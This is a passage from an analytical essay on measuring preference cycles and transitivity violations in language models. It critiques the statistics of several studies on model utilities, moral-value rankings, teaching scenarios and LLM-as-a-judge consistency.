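| 40 | 149 | 2.0% | 0.2 | 80% |

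Halving the number of answers per pair doubles the number of triads and roughly doubles the false cycle rate per triad, so the expected number of false cycles goes up about fourfold. With 20 answers per pair, this perfectly transitive chooser would show at least one false cycle more than half the time. Three recorded cycles would be weak evidence against transitivity, since noise would produce at least that many about 6% of the time.

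More answers per pair also help when testing the fit of a Bradley–Terry model within one complete block. In Makur and Singh's test, the smallest detectable distance from the model is proportional to 1/√(nk), with n items and k answers per pair in each order. A complete block needs about n²k answers, so for a fixed total, researchers can detect a smaller distance by using fewer items and more answers per pair. About 178,000 answers cover 134 items with ten answers per pair in each order, or 95 items with twenty. The smaller block reduces the smallest detectable distance by about 16%, but covers 39 fewer items.

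The researcher can also collect answers in two stages. After 20 answers per pair, most cyclic triads in a small audit will involve at least one close pair. Collecting another 100 answers for every pair in three such triads takes 900 answers, and counting cycles only in the new answers shows which cycles are likely to be real. This removes many false cycles, but it can't recover real ones that the first 20 answers missed. To estimate how many they missed, the researcher has to collect the same extra answers for a random sample of the triads that looked transitive.

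## What more complete designs have found in language models

Asking about every pair closes every triad, so no algorithm can influence which triads are closed. Several studies of language models have done this, mostly with far fewer than 500 items. One found a cycle in about one triad in 450, while another rejected a single noisy ranking as an explanation of the choices in every test in its results table. These findings disagree less than they seem to, because the second study didn't count cycles.

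### Every pair from sets of 50 items

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from five developers. The models had between 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each of the four tasks had 50 items:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice
- which of two US cities has more inhabitants
- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life

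The last two tasks have correct answers. For each task, the researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs in both orders and with four wordings. Two of the wordings gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian.

Their statistic measures how far the choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. They rank the items by Borda count (the average choice probability against all the others) and go through all 19,600 triads. If i, j and k are the items of a triad from highest to lowest, its deficit is

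$$\max\big(\max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk})-p_{ik},\;0\big)$$

where p_ij is the probability that the model picks i over j. For the 90–90–70 chooser, the deficit is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The researchers average the deficits over all triads and subtract the average from simulated choosers whose choice probabilities depend only on the gap in Borda count. What remains is the excess that noise of this kind doesn't explain.

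They report the excess separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The median of the eight values varies from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to 0.092, for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car. A value of 0.092 means that the preference between the outer two items falls short by an average of 9.2 percentage points more than the baseline predicts. Every model except Qwen 2.5 14B has its largest reported excess on the runaway-car task.

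Chawla and colleagues write in one place that they reject the baseline in "nearly all cases" and in another that the violations are significant for all models and tasks. Their table covers 27 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and all 216 separate tests in it are significant at the 5% level, though they claim 1% in the text. Only about 11 would be significant by chance if the baseline were true, so this is overwhelming evidence against it. But the table omits Qwen 3.6 35B on half-lives and gives no p-values for the pooled answers, so it doesn't show which cases were the exceptions.

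A significant result can still be very small. Qwen 3.6 35B's excess of 0.0002 on cities is a fiftieth of a percentage point.

They also report how many triads violate the strong condition, but the figures conflict. For DeepSeek-R1 14B on cities, the average is 5.7% in the main text and 42% in an appendix. The main text may count only violations above some minimum size, though it doesn't mention a minimum. Neither figure is very informative without a baseline. If all three true probabilities in a triad are 95%, sampling error alone will put the estimate for the outer pair below at least one of the others about two thirds of the time, ignoring ties.

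Neither figure is a cycle rate. Chawla and colleagues say they also computed a statistic for weak stochastic transitivity, which would have been closer to a cycle rate, but they don't include it in their table.

### Could one noisy ranking explain the violations?

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the violations if the noise is independent and identically distributed. The conclusion requires identically distributed noise because a Thurstonian model with unequal standard deviations can also violate the strong condition.

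One of their examples could be explained this way. DeepSeek-R1 14B is inconsistent about Denver, the 19th-largest US city. The researchers' fitted model puts Denver third in about 41% of answers and 41st in its most common ranking. To simplify, suppose Denver is 41st in all the other answers and the model ranks the other cities consistently. The city ranked 10th then always beats the city ranked 30th, and each of them beats Denver 59% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the 10th city to beat Denver every time, so the deficit is 41 points. But the majority preferences contain no cycle, because they put the 10th city above the 30th and both above Denver. A Thurstonian model can come close to all three probabilities by giving Denver a very large standard deviation.

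The baseline is also only an approximation for the choosers it is meant to cover. For example, a Bradley–Terry chooser might have many items whose scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 10. It would choose an item over one that scores a point lower 73% of the time, anywhere in the ranking. That one-point gap corresponds to a Borda gap of about 0.10 in the middle of the ranking but only 0.06 at the top. In the middle, a Borda gap of 0.06 corresponds to a choice probability of about 65%. The baseline has to give both pairs with a 0.06 gap the same probability, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

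Chawla and colleagues justify the approximation for scores that are close together, but the scores may be further apart for a model with accurate knowledge of the cities, so I wouldn't read much into Qwen's excess of 0.0002. Excesses of several percentage points are harder to dismiss, but running the test on simulated Bradley–Terry choosers would show how large an excess the approximation can create.

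Testing each order separately leaves position bias in place, because the item earlier in the researchers' list always appears in the same position within each test. Suppose the list is parrot, mug, kayak, with Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the model has a position bias that adds 1.5 to the log-odds of choosing the first option. If the earlier item in the list always comes first, the parrot beats the mug 62% of the time, the mug beats the kayak 62%, and the kayak beats the parrot 62%. These majority preferences form a cycle even though the model's utilities are perfectly consistent. Averaging both orders removes the cycle, and the kayak then beats the mug 65% of the time and the parrot 80%.

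Position bias probably isn't the main cause of the violations, since the pooled answers weight both orders equally and still fail the test in nearly all cases. The results are good evidence against a single set of scores with equal noise. They don't show that a Thurstonian model with unequal noise would fail, or how often majority preferences form cycles.

The researchers describe one cycle in detail, involving the athlete, the executive and the old woman, which they chose from 19,600 triads. With twenty answers per pair, the evenly spaced Bradley–Terry chooser from earlier sections would produce about 60 false majority cycles among that many triads. GPT-OSS 20B strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete, so this cycle is less likely to be due to chance, but one example is little evidence of how common such cycles are.

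### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues' explanation is that a language model holds several rankings, each consistent, and answers from a different one each time. They call this a "parliament of thoughts". They find it plausible because models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from many annotators' feedback.

Their statistical model has up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores, called components, and draws one at random for each answer. With a probability specific to that component, the answer is a coin toss; otherwise, it depends on the component's scores. The researchers summarise the result as an effective number of components, which is 2 for two equally common components and about 1.4 if one of the two accounts for 90% of answers.

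The estimated number of components ranges from 1 to 4.89, and eight of the 28 fits need only one. The highest estimate is for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the runaway-car task. It is close to the cap of five, so that fit may have needed more components than the method allowed. On simulated data, the method recovered up to three components well and five less well. Four of the fits to real data also failed the researchers' convergence checks, so the fitting algorithm may not have settled on a reliable answer.

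To test whether the extra components help, the researchers held out each fifth of the pairs in turn and predicted the choices on it. The mixture matched or beat a single ranking in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and the runaway car, and small or absent for cities and jokes. The researchers describe the fits for cities and jokes as close to a single component, but nine of those 14 fits have an effective number of components of at least 1.6. The method therefore often finds several rankings that barely improve its predictions.

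One mixture component is enough for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, but its excess deficit of 7.7 percentage points is the fifth-largest in the table. The mixture doesn't explain this excess, because a single set of Bradley–Terry scores always satisfies the strong condition.

Some components may also come from differences in how the questions were asked. Chawla and colleagues fit the mixture to answers pooled over four wordings and two orders. If a model ranks jokes one way when given the role of a comedian and another way without a role, the pooled answers are a mixture of two rankings, but a user who sticks to one wording would see only one of them. The researchers did find violations within each wording and order, but they didn't fit a separate mixture to each.

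Choices between pairs can't always identify the rankings in a mixture either. If a model uses the ranking ABC half the time and CBA the other half, it picks each item in every pair 50% of the time. A model that uses ACB and BCA equally often gives the same probabilities. The answers alone can't distinguish these explanations, though the researchers' assumptions about the scores help. They acknowledge that the components still need independent evidence, for example from the model's written reasoning or its internal activity.

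A mixture of rankings limits how often a model can follow a cycle, and researchers can check this limit. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in a mixture of rankings the probabilities of the three statements add up to at most 2. The academic adviser who meets students at the nearest place reaches this limit exactly, with a probability of two thirds for each pair. If a model followed the same cycle 80% of the time on each pair, the sum would be 2.4, which no mixture of rankings could produce.

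If a cycle comes from a mixture, its significance depends on how long each ranking lasts. Suppose a trader offers the adviser swaps around the cycle for a cent each. If she keeps one ranking for the whole conversation, she accepts at most two swaps before refusing one. If she draws a new ranking for every offer, she accepts two thirds of them on average and pays for a full cycle every four or five offers. Chawla and colleagues asked their questions separately, so their results can't distinguish these cases. Asking several questions in one conversation might, although the model could then be consistent only because it can see its earlier answers.

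### Seven moral principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?* tests the mixture idea on all pairs from a much smaller set. The researchers took seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and care for others' physical well-being, and used a one-sentence violation of each. In one set of violations, the one for physical care is a boy throwing rocks at cows. The model sees two violations and picks the morally worse one.

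Each set has seven items, so 21 pairs and 35 triads. There are six sets, from more to less severe violations, and the researchers tested five models on each set in both orders. This gives 60 complete comparison graphs. They read the choice probabilities from the model's first token, with reasoning turned off, so the results have no sampling error. (Three of them, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, had already run choice experiments on transitivity in language models.)

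A graph passes the weak test if one ranking agrees with every majority preference. It passes the high-certainty test if the model follows that ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. For the mixture test, the researchers list all 5,040 rankings of seven items and check whether some weighted combination of them reproduces all 21 pairwise probabilities.

| Model | Weak test (of 12) | High-certainty test (of 12) | Mixture test (of 12) | Cyclic triads (of 420) |
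|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 39 of 2,100 |

The last column counts the cyclic triads that the researchers list for the graphs that failed the weak test. Only 1.9% of all triads are cyclic, but 40% of the graphs fail, because a graph fails if even one of its 35 triads is cyclic. By the same strict standard, a model that tossed a coin for each majority would pass only 0.24% of the time.

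The low pass rate on the mixture test is a problem for the parliament of thoughts. Chawla and colleagues' statistical model is a special case of a mixture of rankings, so it can't exactly reproduce any of the 47 graphs that failed. But the test is exact, so a graph can fail by a very small margin. If a model picks A over B 99% of the time and B over C 99% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 98% of the time to pass, and 97% would fail. At least three of the eight graphs that pass the high-certainty test fail the mixture test. The paper doesn't report how far the failing graphs are from the nearest mixture, so we don't know how badly the explanation fits.

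A model can pass the weak test without having stable preferences. Llama 4, Gemini and Grok each have one set that passes in both orders, but the two rankings are almost exact opposites. Swapping the order reversed 20 of the 21 majority preferences. On those 20 pairs, the model favoured the same label, "1" or "2", in both orders, whichever violation it stood for. Position bias alone can produce this pattern if the pairs follow a fixed list.

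#### What averaging does to cycles

The researchers also averaged each model's choice probabilities over all twelve graphs. Four of the five models then passed both the weak and the mixture tests. Gemini passed the mixture test even though it had failed it on each of the twelve graphs separately. Averaging mixtures always gives a mixture, but averaging choice probabilities that aren't mixtures can easily give one too.

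They call this an aggregation artifact and report that the averaged rankings matched none of the separate ones. That isn't quite right for GPT-5.2, whose averaged ranking is the same as its ranking in both orders of the fourth set. The warning is still important, because a researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that Gemini had stable moral preferences.

Llama 4's cycle rate is 3.3% in its separate graphs, but the researchers list 11 of the 35 triads in its averaged graph as cyclic. That is 31%, more than the 25% expected from coin tosses. Averaging probably raised the rate because opposite answers in the two orders cancel out, which leaves many averages near 50%, where tiny differences decide the majority.

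Averaging over orders is still a sensible way to remove a constant position bias. Averaging over sets with different scenarios is harder to justify, because a model may have good reason to rank loyalty differently when the violations differ. Researchers can report the cycle rate before and after averaging without asking any new questions.

### GPT-5.1 and 144 teaching scenarios

Autenrieth collected the largest complete dataset among these studies. Autenrieth started with 48 principles for the use of AI in education, which a panel of experts had developed, and wrote three scenarios for each: one that follows the principle, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. GPT-5.1 compared all 10,296 pairs of these 144 scenarios ten times each, in German. Comparing the principles directly would have taken 1,128 pairs.

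To measure transitivity, Autenrieth drew 10,000 triads at random and found 22 cycles (0.22%), and so reported 99.78% transitivity. The paper doesn't state whether the cycles were counted in the observed answers or in the fitted utilities, but they must come from the answers, because a fitted Thurstonian model can't produce cycles.

The 95% interval for the cycle rate is about 0.14% to 0.33%. The 144 items form 487,344 triads, so roughly 700 to 1,600 of them are cyclic. Since every pair already has an answer, a computer could check every triad in seconds, which would remove the uncertainty from sampling triads.

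Ties are one of two design features that help keep the rate low. GPT-5.1 split its answers evenly on 1,018 pairs, or 9.9%. (Autenrieth also reports that 82.1% of pairs had no tie, which is inconsistent with this figure.) If the ties are spread evenly, about 27% of triads contain at least one. If those triads count as not cyclic, the rate among the rest is about 0.30%.

The choice of items matters more. Suppose GPT-5.1 always preferred a scenario that follows a principle to a neutral one, and a neutral one to one that contradicts a principle. A triad could then be cyclic only if all three of its scenarios were of the same kind, which is true of 10.6% of triads. All 22 cycles would come from this group, giving it a cycle rate of about 2%. GPT-5.1's real preferences aren't this tidy, but its highest-ranked scenarios mostly follow principles and its lowest-ranked ones contradict them. A list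 that mixes obviously good and obviously bad scenarios will have a low cycle rate even if the model is fairly inconsistent about the good ones.

The fitted utilities predict 9,554 of the 10,296 majority choices, or 92.79%. This is close to the 92% that Mazeika and colleagues reported for GPT-4o, but they measured accuracy on held-out pairs, while Autenrieth measured it on the same pairs used to fit the utilities.

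Most of GPT-5.1's departures from its ranking must involve scenarios with similar utilities. If it reversed 7.2% of pairs at random, the cycle rate would be about 6.7%, thirty times the observed rate. Many of these departures may be ties, since there are more ties than wrong predictions.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two other models gave the better answer. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in these judgements. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare three models' answers to each instruction in AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions for testing language models. They did this for four groups of three models, with different gaps in quality.

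| Gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Both large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large, then small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small, then large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Both small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

The figures are shares of instructions on which the judge violated transitivity. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three models were about equally good, as expected if most cycles come from close pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates were near the 25% expected from coin tosses, however much the models differed in quality. Xu and colleagues suggest that it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones and mostly followed its biases. They averaged the judge's preferences over both orders of the answers, so a judge with only a constant position bias would be close to 50% on every pair, and small random differences would determine which answer it preferred.

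They then averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions and compared 20 models in every pairing. None of the 1,140 triads of models was cyclic, so the averaged preferences gave a consistent ranking, even though the judge was often inconsistent when comparing answers to individual instructions. A few cycles appeared when they asked the judge only once per pair and put the answers in random order.

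Xu and colleagues also propose a way to add a model to such a leaderboard with fewer comparisons. Their algorithm compares the new model with about log₂ M of the M existing ones (five if there are 20), mostly those of similar ability. They found that it ranks models almost as well as comparing every pair. It would be a poor way to measure a judge's overall cycle rate, because it concentrates on the close comparisons on which GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent.

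### Comparing the studies

| Study | Items | Share of pairs asked | Answers per pair | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 | 7.2% | 20 | Cycle probability, triads not clearly specified | 2.5% for GPT-4o, below 1% for the largest models |
| Chawla and colleagues | 50 per task | 100% | Repeated in eight conditions | Excess deficit in strong transitivity | 0.02 to 9.2 percentage points |
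| *Do large language models rank moral values?* | 7 per set | 100% | Token probabilities, each order separate | Graphs without a majority cycle | 36 of 60 (1.9% of triads cyclic) |
| Autenrieth | 144 | 100% | 10 | Majority cycles in 10,000 random triads | 0.22% |
| Xu and colleagues, single instructions | 3 answers | 100% | 4 | Instructions with a violation | 4.0% to 8.5% for GPT-4-Turbo |
| Xu and colleagues, averaged | 20 models | 100% | 4 per instruction | Majority cycles among all triads | None |

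The results of Chawla and colleagues and those of Autenrieth may seem to conflict mostly because they use different statistics, since a deficit in strong transitivity can occur without a majority cycle. Chawla and colleagues could settle this by publishing a majority cycle rate for the answers they already have. The two rates might still be far apart, because the models and tasks also differ.

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios and report perfect or near-perfect transitivity, using yet another statistic. For a triad of portfolios a, b and c, they check the comparison of a with c only if the model's choices on the other two pairs put b in the middle. Every cyclic triad passes this filter, but if the labels are random, only a third of transitive ones do. A model choosing at random would therefore score 50%, rather than the 75% it would score if every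 triad counted, and a score of 99% would correspond to a cycle rate of about 0.3%. Portfolios described by two numbers, expected return and risk, are also easier to rank consistently than jokes or moral violations.

How far apart the items are could explain much of the gap between 0.22% for teaching scenarios and 1.9% for moral violations. Autenrieth's list contains deliberate opposites, while each moral set contains violations of roughly similar severity. Autenrieth also averaged both orders, and the moral study kept them separate. The model matters too. On the same moral violations, Llama 4 had seven times as many cyclic triads as GPT-5.2, which the design cannot explain because it was the same for both.

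GPT-5.1's rate is also less than a tenth of GPT-4o's 2.5%. GPT-5.1 may be more consistent, but the two studies differ in almost everything else, including the items, the number of answers, how they sampled triads and perhaps how they treated ties, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of asking about only 7.2% of pairs.

A cleaner test would be to delete most of the pairs from a complete dataset and recompute the cycle rate. No published study seems to have done this with a language model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues' rule would keep 2,065 of the pairs among Autenrieth's 144 items, or 20%. If that many pairs were chosen at random, about 3,900 triangles would have all three pairs compared, and eight or nine of those triangles should be cyclic. If only 7.2% of the pairs were kept, there would be about 180 such triangles, and the chance that none were cyclic would be about two in three.

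*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* develops tests for cyclic preferences in sparse random graphs, and running them on thinned data of this kind would show how much they miss. A researcher could also run the active selection algorithm on Autenrieth's stored answers instead of querying GPT-5.1 again. Comparing the cycle rate among the triangles the algorithm closes with the 0.22% rate for random triads would measure how much active selection distorts the rate for a real language model.
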